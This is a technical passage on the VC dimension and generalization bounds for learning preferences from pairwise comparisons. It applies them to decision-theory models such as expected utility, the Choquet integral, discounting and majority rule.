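In general, requiring positive weights lowers the VC dimension from d to d − 1. With two weights, setting the weight on size to 1 leaves only w₂ free. Two comparisons divide its range into at most three intervals, too few for four labellings, so the VC dimension is 1. Chase and Prasad (2018), in *Learning Time Dependent Choice*, study people who choose between plans that pay out over T periods. For weighted sums of the payoffs, they quote a lower bound of T − 1 and an upper bound of T + 1 on the VC dimension, and the exact value is T.

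The result for orders is a special case. A function that stores a separate number for each of n items is linear in n features, each equal to 1 for one item and 0 for the others. The difference vector of any pair then contains one 1, one −1 and zeros elsewhere. Its entries sum to zero, so all the difference vectors lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions.

### Which classes are learnable

A class of preferences is learnable from random comparisons if some algorithm, for every error ε and failure probability δ, has true error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ after enough comparisons. The number of comparisons needed may depend on ε and δ, but the same number must suffice for every distribution of pairs and every function in the class that might have produced the labels. Chase and Prasad state the central theorem, which Blumer and colleagues proved in 1989. Under a measurability condition,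 a class of preferences is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

If a class of preference functions has infinite VC dimension, no number of comparisons is enough to guarantee learning. For every n, the class shatters some set of 2n pairs. Suppose the distribution picks evenly among those pairs and a fair coin toss sets the label of each one. A training sample of n comparisons leaves at least half of the pairs unseen. Some function in the class fits the training data together with any labelling of the unseen pairs, so the training data give no information about them. Any algorithm gets half of the unseen pairs wrong on average, so its expected true error is at least 1/4.

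The measurability condition excludes classes so irregular that some of the probabilities in the proof do not exist. Pestov (2011), in *PAC learnability versus VC dimension*, describes a class that violates it. Under the Continuum Hypothesis, an assumption in set theory, the points between 0 and 1 can be put in an ordering, unrelated to their size, in which only countably many points come before any given one. The class consists of all initial segments of this ordering. Its VC dimension is 1, and each segment has probability zero under the uniform distribution. But for any finite sample, some segment contains every sampled point, so its observed frequency is 100%. Pestov considers it arguable that no class used in practice is this irregular, and notes that most writers omit the condition. Under a weaker assumption than the Continuum Hypothesis, he proves that every class of finite VC dimension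 is learnable, although not by every algorithm that fits the data.

### Why a finite VC dimension is enough

From here on, let h stand for the VC dimension and g for a preference function. Start with one function g chosen before anyone looks at the data. Its training error is an ordinary sample average, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far that average can fall below the true error:

P(E_D(g) − Ê(g) > ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

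If a preference function is chosen without using the data, then with 1,000 comparisons there is less than a 0.7% chance that its true error is more than five percentage points above its training error. However, a learning algorithm uses the data to pick its function, so it tends to pick one whose training error is low partly by luck.

If the class has N functions, the chance that at least one of them has a gap larger than ε is at most N times as large. This step is the union bound. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no gap in the class exceeds

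√(ln(N/δ) / (2n)).

The class of all orders of 50 items contains N = 50!, or about 3 × 10^64, functions. With δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.28 at 1,000 comparisons and 0.087 at 10,000. So large a class is manageable because the limit depends on N only through its logarithm.

Linear classes contain infinitely many functions, so this formula does not apply to them directly. But many of those functions give identical answers on the training comparisons. With two features, n comparisons divide the possible weights into at most 2n sectors, and all weights in a sector give the same answers. A thousand comparisons therefore have at most 2,000 realisable labellings, out of 2^1000 possible ones. Sauer's lemma gives a similar bound for every class of finite VC dimension h. When n is at least h, the class can realise at most (en/h)^h labellings of n comparisons. The number of labellings can double with each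 new comparison up to n = h, but beyond that it grows no faster than a power of n.

Functions that agree on every training comparison can still have different true errors, so the proof replaces the true error with the error on a hypothetical second sample of n comparisons. Only the labellings of the 2n comparisons then matter, and there are at most (2en/h)^h of them. For each labelling, the chance that the error rates on the two samples differ greatly shrinks exponentially with n. The union bound multiplies this chance by the number of labellings, which grows only polynomially with n, so the product still goes to zero.

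This result is called uniform convergence because the training errors of all functions in the class approach their true errors together. It justifies choosing the function with the lowest training error. If every function's training error is within ε of its true error, the chosen function's true error is within 2ε of the lowest in the class.

### Vapnik's bound

In Vapnik's version of the argument, the probability that some function has a gap larger than ε is at most 4 × (2en/h)^h × e^(−nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives a limit that holds for every function in the class at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

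E_D(g) − Ê(g) ≤ √{[h(ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ)] / n}.

The first term in the square brackets comes from the number of labellings and the second from the required confidence. For δ = 0.05 the limits are as follows.

| VC dimension | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.050 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.095 | 0.034 |
| 49 (orders of 50 items) | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.068 |
| 1,000 | above 1 | 0.63 | 0.25 |

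A linear value function with ten features and a training error of 5% on 1,000 comparisons has a true error of at most 31%, with 95% confidence. With 10,000 comparisons and the same training error, the limit is 14.5%. The bound depends mainly on the ratio of comparisons (n) to VC dimension (h), so a class with ten times the VC dimension needs about ten times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

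The constants in these bounds vary between proofs. To keep every gap below 0.1 when h = 10 and δ = 0.05, Vapnik's formula requires about 9,000 comparisons, while one that Pestov describes as typical but far from optimal requires about 880,000. Counting the possible orders directly can also give a tighter bound than using VC dimension. For orders of 50 items and 1,000 comparisons, Vapnik's formula gives 0.48, while the direct count gave 0.28.

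Far fewer comparisons are needed if the labels contain no noise and some function in the class fits them all. A function with a true error above ε reproduces n labels with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, so the comparisons quickly rule out bad functions. For orders of 50 items, about 3,000 noise-free comparisons ensure, with 95% confidence, that any order that fits them all has a true error below 5%. With noisy labels, about 30,000 comparisons are needed to keep the gap between training and true error below five percentage points. Chase and Prasad report that Hanneke established the best possible rate for noise-free data in 2016, which is (h + ln(1/δ))/ε comparisons, up to a constant factor. Ge and colleagues obtain the same rate for linear utilities, with the number of features in place of h.

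Noise is a more serious obstacle to recovering a person's true order of preference than to predicting their noisy answers. Ge and colleagues prove that, under Bradley–Terry noise, no algorithm can learn the true order efficiently for every distribution of pairs. Their proof uses a distribution that always returns the same pair of options, which have almost equal value. For the majority of labels to be right with 95% probability, it takes about 6,800 labels if each is right 51% of the time, and about 680,000 if each is right 50.1% of the time.

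This result is compatible with uniform convergence, which concerns error measured against the labels. When labels are right 50.1% of the time, predicting the wrong option raises that error by only 0.2 percentage points. Ge and colleagues also show that the true order can be learned efficiently under conditions that limit how often such near-ties occur.

### Pairs that share items

The bounds so far assume that the training comparisons are independent. Suppose a researcher picks 50 flats at random, has a valuer grade each one, and turns the grades into all 1,225 possible comparisons. These comparisons come from only 50 independent draws, and one badly graded flat affects 49 of them.

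As with test splits, this matters only if the function has to judge new items. Ailon draws pairs at random from a fixed set of items. The draws are independent even when the pairs share items, and his bound applies to other pairs from the same set. Predicting preferences between new flats requires training on many flats as well as many pairs.

The standard argument divides the 1,225 comparisons among 50 flats into 49 rounds of 25, like a round-robin tournament in which each team plays once per round. No two comparisons in a round share a flat, so the 25 comparisons are independent. The overall training error is the average of the 49 round averages, and exponential bounds such as Hoeffding's, if they hold for each round, also hold for this average. The bound for all 1,225 comparisons is therefore the same as for 25 independent ones.

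Error bounds are much looser with 25 independent comparisons than with 1,225. For one function chosen in advance, the 95% limit on the gap between observed and true error rises from 0.035 to 0.24. For a linear class with two features, Vapnik's formula gives a limit of 0.13 with 1,225 comparisons and 0.72 with 25, which is too large to be useful.

Statisticians call an average over all pairs from one sample a U-statistic. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis built a theory of ranking on U-statistics in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* (2008). According to *Scaling-up Empirical Risk Minimization* (2015), their results rely on Hoeffding's representation, the general form of the round-robin argument. A finer analysis splits a U-statistic into a sum of separate contributions from each item, plus a remainder that is usually small. Clémençon and colleagues used a similar decomposition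 in 2021 to obtain guarantees for other measures of ranking quality, including versions of DCG.

The variance of a U-statistic shows when the figure of 25 is too pessimistic. Let ρ be the correlation between a function's errors on two comparisons that share one item. With k items, the variance of the training error is larger than it would be for independent comparisons by a factor of

1 + 2(k − 2)ρ.

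The correlation ρ lies between 0 and 1/2. At ρ = 1/2, the factor for 50 items is 49, so the 1,225 comparisons are worth exactly 25 independent ones. They are worth about 116 at ρ = 0.1 and all 1,225 at ρ = 0. When ρ is high, labelling every pair adds little. At ρ = 1/2, a random 250 of the pairs are already worth about 23 independent comparisons, so the researcher would do better to spend the remaining effort on new flats.

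Many datasets lack the regular structure of a round robin. *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (Zhang and Amini, 2022) surveys a method that can handle them. Each comparison is a dot, and a line joins any two comparisons that depend on each other. The dots are then coloured so that no two joined dots share a colour. Comparisons of the same colour are independent, so each colour serves as a round. The effective number of comparisons is the actual number divided by the number of colours needed, or by a slightly smaller figure if a dot may be split between colours.

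For the 50 flats this again gives 1,225/49 = 25. Zhang and Amini also show that when every good item is paired with every bad one, the effective number of comparisons is the size of the smaller group, so 10 relevant documents and 1,000 irrelevant ones give 10,000 comparisons that count as 10. Suppose a reward model is trained on 1,000 prompts with four responses each, and people compare all six pairs of responses to each prompt. If responses to the same prompt are otherwise unrelated, each prompt needs three colours and the 6,000 comparisons count as 2,000. If the shared prompt makes all six comparisons dependent, they count as 1,000.

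### Rademacher complexity and stability

Vapnik's bound uses nothing about the training comparisons except their number. Rademacher complexity also takes account of which pairs they contain. Keep the n training pairs, replace their labels with coin tosses σ₁, …, σₙ, each equal to 1 or −1, and find the function in the class that fits the coin tosses best. With g's answers also written as 1 or −1, the Rademacher complexity is the average quality of that fit:

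R̂ = average over σ of [ max over g of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ, yᵢ) ].

R̂ is 1 if the class shatters the training pairs, because it then fits every sequence of coin tosses, and near 0 if the class cannot fit random labels better than chance. In the flat example, a linear class with no restriction on the signs of its weights reproduces six of the eight labellings exactly and gets two of the three labels right in each of the other two. Its complexity is therefore (6 × 1 + 2 × 1/3)/8 = 5/6.

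For independent comparisons, the general bound in Zhang and Amini's survey implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

E_D(g) ≤ Ê(g) + R̂ + 3√(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

Rademacher complexity can also reflect limits on the size of the weights, which VC dimension ignores. This requires applying the same definition to the margins of a linear value function instead of its answers. If the weight vector has length at most B and no difference vector is longer than Γ, the complexity is at most BΓ/√n, whatever the number of features. With BΓ = 5 and 10,000 comparisons, it is at most 0.05. This result is useful only if the training error penalises small margins as well as wrong answers. Halving all the weights halves the length of the weight vector without changing any ranking, so a limit on B has no effect on an error that depends only on the ranking.

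Lei and Shi (2023), in *Pairwise Ranking with Gaussian Kernels*, combine U-statistics with a local version of Rademacher complexity to study a flexible class of functions that compare pairs directly. They show that the error shrinks faster when the labels contain little noise. The speed of learning can also depend on the intrinsic dimension of the data rather than on the number of recorded features. If 100 measurements of a flat mostly reflect its size and location, the learning problem may be closer to one with two features.

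Algorithmic stability does not require a measure of the whole class. An algorithm is stable if removing any one training comparison changes its loss on any other comparison by at most a small amount β. Such an algorithm cannot have fitted an accident of a single comparison very closely. For a loss between 0 and 1 and independent comparisons, the expected loss exceeds the training loss by at most

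2β + (4nβ + 1)√(ln(1/δ) / (2n)),

with probability at least 1 − δ. If β = 1/n, the limit at 10,000 comparisons is 0.06. An algorithm that picks any weights that fit the data is not stable. If the flat hunter's data lose the comparison that requires w₂ < 2, the fitted w₂ can become arbitrarily large. A penalty on large weights, known as regularisation, prevents such jumps.

Agarwal and Niyogi (2009) applied this approach to ranking in *Generalization Bounds for Ranking Algorithms via Algorithmic Stability*. They proved that kernel methods, which can fit highly curved value functions, are stable when they include such a penalty. They also point out that bounds based on uniform convergence often do not apply to these methods. Shared items weaken stability bounds too. Zhang and Amini's version multiplies the term 2β by one more than the largest number of other comparisons that any comparison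 depends on. When 50 flats supply all 1,225 pairs, each comparison shares a flat with 96 others, so the multiplier is 97.

### What the bounds assume

All these bounds assume that new comparisons come from the same distribution as the training comparisons. If an estate agent starts sending only difficult pairs, a bound for pairs drawn from the whole market no longer applies. The bounds also limit only the average error over the distribution, so the error may be much higher among the options that the function scores highest.

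The Vapnik and Rademacher bounds also require the researcher to fix the class before seeing the labels. A researcher who tries 100 possible criteria and keeps the three that fit best has searched a much larger class than the linear functions of those three. A valid bound has to account for every set of criteria the researcher could have chosen.

An error bound is only an upper limit, so a function can predict well even when its bound is large. Suppose the flat hunter answers without noise, and w₂ is the only unknown weight. Each comparison that involves a trade-off shows whether w₂ lies above or below some threshold. After 100 random comparisons, any weight that fits all the answers has a true error of less than 2% on average. Vapnik's formula, with h = 1 and n = 100, allows a gap of 33 percentage points between training error and true error. The formula is looser because it also covers noisy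 labels, unfavourable distributions and the worst-case function in the class.

Hanneke's result shows that some of this caution is unavoidable, because for any class with a large VC dimension there are distributions on which every algorithm needs many comparisons. But a particular dataset may not resemble those distributions, and a researcher who can choose which pairs to ask about may be able to avoid the problem. Ailon considers the goal of placing items, on average, within a fixed number of places of their best positions. If the pairs are chosen at random, the VC bound guarantees this only with at least as many labels as there are pairs. Ailon's algorithm uses earlier answers to choose which pairs to ask about next. It finds an order whose number of disagreements with the comparisons is within a small percentage of the minimum, and the number of labels it needs grows only slightly faster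 than the number of items.

A held-out test usually gives a much tighter limit on a single function's true error than Vapnik's formula does. With 10,000 independent test comparisons, the true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the test error, with 95% confidence. With 10,000 training comparisons and a VC dimension of only 10, Vapnik's formula allows the true error to be up to 9.5 points above the training error. The formula gives no useful limit for a neural reward model that can shatter its entire training set, though the model may still predict new comparisons well.

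## The VC dimension of common preference models

Preference models with the same number of inputs can have very different VC dimensions, depending on how they combine those inputs. With ten criteria, states or time periods, the VC dimension can be 5 or less, or infinite. The choice of model therefore affects how many comparisons a general guarantee requires.

### Falsifiability

Economists describe choice under uncertainty as a choice between acts. An act lists a payoff for each possible state of the world, such as 3 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry. In the expected utility model, a person assigns a probability to each state and prefers the act with the higher expected payoff. The expected payoff is a weighted sum of the act's payoffs, and the probabilities are the unknown weights.

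Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, use VC dimension to measure how easily an experiment could refute a theory of choice. They imagine Alice, who designs a questionnaire to test her theory but cannot influence the subject's answers, and Bob, a journal editor. Bob worries that she has picked a set of pairs that her theory shatters, meaning that it could explain any answers. The VC dimension is the size of the largest such questionnaire. If Alice asks more questions than that, at least one pattern of answers would refute her theory.

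Basu and Echenique say the VC dimension of expected utility is the number of states. With ten states, the subject in their example compares a sure payoff of 1/10 with each of ten bets, each paying 1 in a different state. But no probabilities can explain a subject who refuses all ten bets, because ten probabilities below 1/10 add up to less than 1. The exact value for ten states is 9, by the earlier result that requiring positive weights lowers the VC dimension of a linear class by one. Either way, the VC dimension grows linearly with the number of states.

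A questionnaire only slightly longer than the VC dimension is a weak test, because the theory may still fit almost every pattern of answers. Sauer's lemma, in its exact form, limits the number of patterns that a class of VC dimension h can fit on n questions to

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, h),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With ten states, expected utility fits at most 41% of the possible patterns on 20 questions, and at most 0.034% on 40. A subject who tossed a coin for each answer would pass the 40-question test less than once in 2,900 attempts.

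These figures assume that the analyst already knows how much each payoff is worth to the person. If the analyst also has to learn how the person values money, the VC dimension is higher.

### Models that add up separate contributions

An additive value function gives each criterion its own curve and adds up the results:

f(x) = u₁(x₁) + … + u_m(x_m).

A curve can rise steeply at first and then level off, so an extra point for size can matter more in a small flat than in a large one. UTA uses curves made of straight segments. With s segments for each of m criteria, the function is linear in ms unknowns, which are the rises over each segment. These rises are positive, so the VC dimension is at most ms − 1.

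If there are at least two criteria, some set of ms − 1 comparisons reaches this limit. Each comparison trades one segment on one criterion for one segment on another, so the answer depends on which of the two rises is larger. If the comparisons link all the rises without forming a loop, every labelling is possible, as with orders of items. Three criteria with four segments each give a VC dimension of 11, compared with 2 for a weighted sum of the same criteria. If the curves can be any increasing functions, the number of segments has no limit, and the VC dimension is infinite.

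Discounted utility has a similar structure. It is a weighted sum of payoffs over T periods, with weights that decrease from each period to the next. Chase and Prasad show that its VC dimension is between T − 1 and T + 1, the same bounds as for unrestricted weights. For the lower bound, they use questions like "95 in period t, or 100 in period t + 1?" Each answer shows whether the weight falls by more or less than 5% between the two periods, and every combination of answers is possible because a person can be patient at some times and impatient at others. The upper bound can also be reduced to T − 1, because each weight is the sum of all the later drops in weight, and these drops are positive.

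### Models with one or two unknown numbers

Exponential discounting gives period t a weight of δ^t, so δ is the only unknown. The difference in value between two plans is then a polynomial in δ. Apart from a common factor of δ, its degree is at most T − 1, so the person's preference can switch at most T − 1 times as δ varies. The switching points of n comparisons divide the range of δ into at most n(T − 1) + 1 intervals, each with its own labelling. Shattering n comparisons requires

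2^n ≤ n(T − 1) + 1.

With 100 periods, this holds for n = 9 but not for n = 10, so the VC dimension is at most 9. With unrestricted decreasing weights, it is 99. For 1,000 comparisons, Vapnik's formula bounds the gap between training error and true error at 25 percentage points in the exponential model and 63 in the unrestricted one.

Chase and Prasad also prove a lower bound of log₂(T − 1), and show that the VC dimension grows at the same rate for two other common models. Hyperbolic discounting uses weights of 1/(1 + αt), and quasi-hyperbolic discounting multiplies all future payoffs by an extra factor β. Although β is a second unknown, it adds very little to the VC dimension.

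The lower VC dimension is useful only if the model is close to the truth. Under exponential discounting, someone who would rather have 95 today than 100 tomorrow must also prefer 95 in 365 days to 100 in 366 days. Many people are less impatient about the distant future, and an exponential model would underfit their choices.

Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues apply a similar argument to decisions made on behalf of a group. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024), an official chooses between policies that give each of d people some utility, and an analyst tries to infer how the official combines those utilities. The model is a weighted power mean,

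M(u) = (w₁u₁^p + … + w_d u_d^p)^(1/p),

in which p expresses the official's attitude to inequality. At p = 1 the mean is an ordinary weighted average, and as p falls towards −∞ it approaches the utility of the worst-off person. Suppose that one policy gives two people utilities of 4 and 1, and another gives them 2 each. With equal weights, an official with p above 0 prefers the first policy, and one with p below 0 prefers the second.

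When the weights are known, Pardeshi and colleagues find a VC dimension of at least log₂ d + 1 and less than 2(log₂ d + 1). Each comparison again has a limited number of switching points, this time as p varies. When the weights are unknown, the VC dimension is at least d − 1 and less than 8(d log₂ d + 1). Their simulations use utility functions for 18 people involved in a food-donation service. With d = 18, the VC dimension is at most 10 with known weights and between 17 and 608 with unknown weights.

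The number of parameters in a model does not reliably indicate its VC dimension. Basu and Echenique point out that some models with a single parameter have infinite VC dimension. In a standard example, x is preferred to y when sin(ω(x − y)) is positive. The only parameter is ω, but a large ω makes the sine change sign so often that the model can shatter sets of any size. One-parameter discounting has finite VC dimension because a polynomial of fixed degree changes sign only a limited number of times.

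### The Choquet integral

A weighted sum cannot represent two criteria that matter more together than separately, so decision analysts often use the Choquet integral instead. Its parameters form a fuzzy measure μ, which gives a weight to every group of criteria. The empty group has weight 0, the full group has weight 1, and adding a criterion to a group never lowers its weight.

For two criteria, the integral is the lower score plus the difference between the scores multiplied by the weight of the higher-scoring criterion. Suppose the flat hunter gives size alone a weight of 0.2 and closeness alone a weight of 0.3. The flat (8, 3) scores 3 + 5 × 0.2 = 4, and (5, 5) scores 5. An ordinary average would put (8, 3) ahead, at 5.5 to 5. If both single weights are 0.7, (8, 3) scores 6.5 and beats (5, 5). This second fuzzy measure suits the person from the earlier example who disliked compromises.

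For m criteria, sort an option's scores from lowest to highest, x₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍ₘ₎, and set x₍₀₎ = 0. Then

C(x) = Σ (x₍ᵢ₎ − x₍ᵢ₋₁₎) × μ(Aᵢ),

where Aᵢ is the group of criteria from position i upwards. An equivalent formula gives each group T a separate contribution m(T), known as its Möbius weight:

C(x) = Σ m(T) × (lowest score in T).

In the first flat example, the Möbius weights are 0.2 for size, 0.3 for closeness and 0.5 for the pair. The flat (8, 3) scores 0.2 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4, as before.

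Hüllermeier and Fallah Tehrani, in *On the VC-Dimension of the Choquet Integral* (2012), study classifiers that accept an option if its Choquet integral exceeds a threshold β. The integral is a linear function of the lowest scores in the 2^m − 1 non-empty groups of the m criteria. A linear classifier with a free threshold has a VC dimension one higher than its number of features, so the VC dimension of these classifiers is at most 2^m.

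The lower bound comes from options that score 1 on ⌊m/2⌋ of the m criteria and 0 on the rest. There are C(m, ⌊m/2⌋) of these options. None of them meets all the criteria that another meets, so the sets of criteria they meet form an antichain. To show that the class shatters these options, let P be any non-empty set of them to accept. For each option in P, give the set of criteria it meets a Möbius weight of 1/|P|, and give every other set of criteria a weight of zero.

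An option in P then scores 1/|P|, and an option outside P scores 0 because every group with a positive weight contains at least one criterion that the option fails. A threshold of 1/(2|P|) separates the two. Putting all the weight on the full group of criteria rejects all the options, because none of them meets every criterion. The classifiers can therefore produce every labelling.

With four criteria, for example, six options meet exactly two criteria each. If the pair of criteria 1 and 2 and the pair of criteria 3 and 4 each have a weight of 1/2, the model accepts only the two of these options that complete one of those pairs. The option that meets criteria 1 and 3 scores zero because it completes neither pair.

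With ten criteria, the VC dimension is between 252 and 1,024. If it is 252, Vapnik's formula with 1,000 examples allows the true error to exceed the training error by up to 88 percentage points. A bound this loose is almost uninformative, since tossing a coin gives an error of 50%. Limiting this gap to ten points would take about 213,000 examples, and more if the VC dimension is above 252.

Monotonicity, the requirement that a better score on any criterion never lowers the integral, does not prevent this growth. It restricts the labels only when one option is at least as good as another on every criterion, which never happens within an antichain. Hüllermeier and Fallah Tehrani recommend limiting the size of the groups that can have Möbius weights. With groups of at most k criteria, their proof gives a lower bound on the VC dimension of C(m, k) for k up to half of m. For ten criteria with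 interactions only between pairs, the VC dimension is therefore at least 45. Counting features as before gives an upper limit of 56, from ten single criteria, 45 pairs and the threshold.

These results concern classifiers that judge one option at a time, but Basu and Echenique obtain the same lower bound for comparisons in the Choquet expected utility model, where groups of states replace groups of criteria. They compare a sure payoff of 1/2 with bets that each pay 1 in half of the states. The person accepts a bet if the group of states in which it pays has a weight of at least 1/2. Since none of these groups contains another, their weights can be above or below 1/2 in any combination. For 20 states, the VC dimension is more than 180,000.

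### Conditional preferences and majority-rule sorting

A conditional preference network lets the preferred value of one attribute depend on the values of others. For example, someone might prefer white wine with fish and red wine with meat. For each attribute, the network has a table listing the preferred value for every combination of values of the attributes it depends on. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, study comparisons between options that differ in only one attribute. For n attributes with two values each, they find that the class of acyclic networks, which have no circular dependencies, has a VC dimension of 2^n − 1.

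The number of rows in the tables explains this value. If the attributes are arranged in a sequence and each one depends on all the earlier ones, the tables have 1, 2, 4, …, 2^(n−1) rows, or 2^n − 1 in total. Each row can take either preference independently of the others, so a set with one comparison for each row is shattered. No larger set can be shattered, because an acyclic network never produces a cycle of preferences. Its answers therefore always agree with some order of the 2^n options, and the class of all such orders has VC dimension 2^n − 1. On these comparisons, acyclic networks have the same VC dimension as unrestricted orders.

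Limiting the dependencies greatly reduces the number of rows. If each attribute can depend on at most k others, Alanazi and colleagues prove that the VC dimension is at least (n − k)2^k + 2^k − 1. Their result corrects an earlier published bound that was wrong for large k. With ten attributes, the lower bound falls from 1,023 without a limit to 35 when k = 2.

Majority-rule sorting allows much less interaction between criteria than the Choquet integral. Each criterion has a threshold and a weight, and an option goes in the better of two categories if the weights of the criteria it passes add up to at least a required total. With m criteria, the method shatters at least m options. If each option passes a different single criterion, then setting that criterion's weight above or below the required total puts the option in either category without affecting the others.

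Counting the possible labellings gives an upper limit on the VC dimension. On n options, each threshold can fall in at most n + 1 places, so the thresholds can produce at most (n + 1)^m tables of passes and failures. For each table, the model reduces to a linear classifier with VC dimension at most m + 1, which can produce at most (en/(m + 1))^(m+1) labellings. With ten criteria, the product of these two numbers is less than 2^n when n = 124, so the VC dimension is between 10 and 123. In general, it grows no faster than m log m.

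### Max–min expected utility

People often prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds, in ways that no single set of probabilities can explain. The max–min expected utility model allows for this. A person has several probability distributions in mind and judges each act by its lowest expected payoff among them. Basu and Echenique prove that the VC dimension is 2 with two states and infinite with three or more. Their proof for three states uses acts that lie along a curve, such as these four:

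| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.96 | −0.16 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.84 | −0.24 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.64 | −0.24 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.36 | −0.16 |

The person compares each act with a sure payoff of zero. Under probabilities of 7/33, 3/33 and 23/33 for the three states, act B has an expected payoff of about −0.006, and the other three acts have positive expected payoffs. Each of the other acts also has a distribution under which only that act has a negative expected payoff. Someone who considers only the distributions for B and D will reject those two acts and accept A and C. Any other set of rejections is possible in the same way, so the model shatters the four comparisons.

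The formula (r, 1 − r², −r(1 − r)) produces these acts, with r equal to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The construction works for any number of values of r between 0 and 1, so there is no largest shattered set. A theorist who chooses the questions can therefore always design a longer questionnaire for which max–min expected utility fits every possible set of answers.

The model can fit any answers to these questions only because the number of distributions has no limit. Each rejected act in the example needs its own distribution. If the analyst assumes that the person's set of distributions has at most a fixed number of corners, the VC dimension becomes finite. The welfare functions of Pardeshi and colleagues also include a worst-case rule, which judges a policy by the utility of the worst-off person. That rule does not make the VC dimension infinite, because the analyst knows everyone's utility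 and has no set of distributions to learn.

### Majority decisions

A committee's choices are harder to learn than one person's. Salant (2007), in *On the learnability of majority rule*, studies committees that choose between two alternatives at a time by majority vote. Each member ranks all N alternatives, but the majority's choices can form a cycle.

For one person, the VC dimension is N − 1. For three members, Salant proves that it is at least 3(N − 2). The proof picks three alternatives and compares each with all the others. In comparisons involving the first, one member ranks it above almost everything and another ranks it below almost everything. Their votes cancel, so the third member decides the outcomes and can produce any pattern of them. A different member decides the comparisons for each of the other two alternatives. Each member can therefore add roughly as much to the VC dimension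 as a single person has alone.

With N alternatives, a three-member committee has at most (N!)³ combinations of preference orders, which gives an upper limit on its VC dimension. For 50 alternatives, the VC dimension is between 144 and 642, compared with 49 for one person. Salant also proves an upper limit of 99N, which shows that the VC dimension grows linearly with N, but this limit is weaker than his simpler one of 3N log₂ N when there are fewer than about 8.6 billion alternatives.

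For a committee of r members choosing among N alternatives, the VC dimension is at least Nr − r². A large enough committee can produce any pattern of choices between pairs, so its VC dimension is N(N − 1)/2, the number of pairs. But if every decision has the support of at least a share 1/2 + ε of the members, the number of comparisons needed to learn the committee's choices grows only linearly with N, however many members there are. This is because a small random sample of the members would usually reach the same decisions as the full committee, so the class is not much richer than that of a small committee.

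The same results apply to one person who ranks the options on several criteria and chooses whichever wins on most of them.

Predicting most of a committee's choices is much easier than deducing all of them. Suppose an observer has seen a three-member committee choose between every pair of five alternatives except 1 and 5, and every choice agrees with the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The committee may still choose 5 over 1, as it does if its members have the orders 12345, 51234 and 23451. Salant proves that, in the worst case, an observer has to see the committee's decision on every pair to know them all.

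### Values compared

The table gives each model's VC dimension for comparisons, except for the threshold and sorting models, which classify single options. In the last column, the number of states, criteria, periods, attributes, people or alternatives is ten.

| Model | VC dimension | With n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, n states | n − 1 | 9 |
| Choquet expected utility, n states | At least C(n, ⌊n/2⌋); grows exponentially | At least 252 |
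| Max–min expected utility, n states | Infinite for n ≥ 3 | Infinite |
| Choquet threshold classifier, n criteria | C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) to 2^n | 252 to 1,024 |
| The same, with interactions only between pairs | At least n(n − 1)/2 | 45 to 56 |
| Additive value function, n criteria with 4 segments each | 4n − 1 | 39 |
| Majority-rule sorting, n criteria | At least n; at most of order n log n | 10 to 123 |
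| Discounting with any decreasing weights, n periods | n − 1 | 9 |
| Exponential or hyperbolic discounting, n periods | Grows like log₂(n − 1) | At most 5 |
| Acyclic conditional preference network, n attributes | 2^n − 1 | 1,023 |
| Power-mean welfare, n people, known weights | Less than 2(log₂ n + 1) | At most 8 |
| Power-mean welfare, n people, unknown weights | n − 1 to 8(n log₂ n + 1) | 9 to 273 |
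| Three-member committee, n alternatives | At least 3(n − 2) | 24 to 45 |

The upper figure for the three-member committee is simply the number of pairs among ten alternatives.

### Consistency without a rate

An infinite VC dimension rules out a single guarantee that covers every distribution of pairs, but an analyst may still be able to learn from any one distribution, given enough comparisons. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2021), Chambers, Echenique and Lambert prove such a result for a wide range of preference models. Their estimator picks the preference in the class that disagrees with the fewest observed choices. It is consistent, meaning that the estimate converges to the person's true preference as the number of choices grows, even if the choices are noisy and the class has infinite VC dimension.

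The theorem requires the class to be closed, meaning that the limit of any convergent sequence of preferences in the class is also in the class. The preferences must be continuous, so that small changes to the options cannot reverse a strict preference. They must also be locally strict, meaning that if x is at least as good as y, there is a strict preference between some options arbitrarily close to x and y. The pairs must be independent draws from a distribution that covers the whole space of pairs and gives ties zero probability. The person must choose the better option more than half the time on every pair without a tie.

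Max–min expected utility satisfies the conditions on the class because the limit of a sequence of sets of distributions is another such set, and adding a small amount to every payoff of an act makes it strictly better. If the payoffs in the questions come from a smooth distribution, such as a bell curve, a small change in the person's set of distributions changes the answers to only a small share of the questions. The analyst therefore needs only an approximation of the set to predict most answers, and for any desired accuracy, a finite list of candidate sets is enough.

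The length of that list depends on how the questions are distributed. If almost all of them lie very close to 10,000 acts on the curve, the answers for one act give hardly any information about the answers for the others, so 1,000 choices leave most of the answers unpredictable. For any larger sample, there is a distribution that has the same effect with more acts on the curve. Basu and Echenique therefore classify the model as not learnable, even though they consider only distributions that cover the whole space.

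When the VC dimension is finite, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert also obtain a rate of convergence that holds for every preference in the class. For a max–min model, consistency alone guarantees that the estimate will eventually be right as choices accumulate, but it doesn't bound the error after, for example, 200 choices.

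## Overfitting a small set of comparisons and ways to limit it

A decision analyst may have fewer than a dozen comparisons, and even a large dataset may contain only a few for each item. With so little data, an algorithm can easily reach zero training error and still predict badly. It may have fitted mistakes in the answers, pushed the scores to extremes that the answers do not justify, or picked one of many functions that fit equally well but give different predictions for new options.

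### Fitting noise

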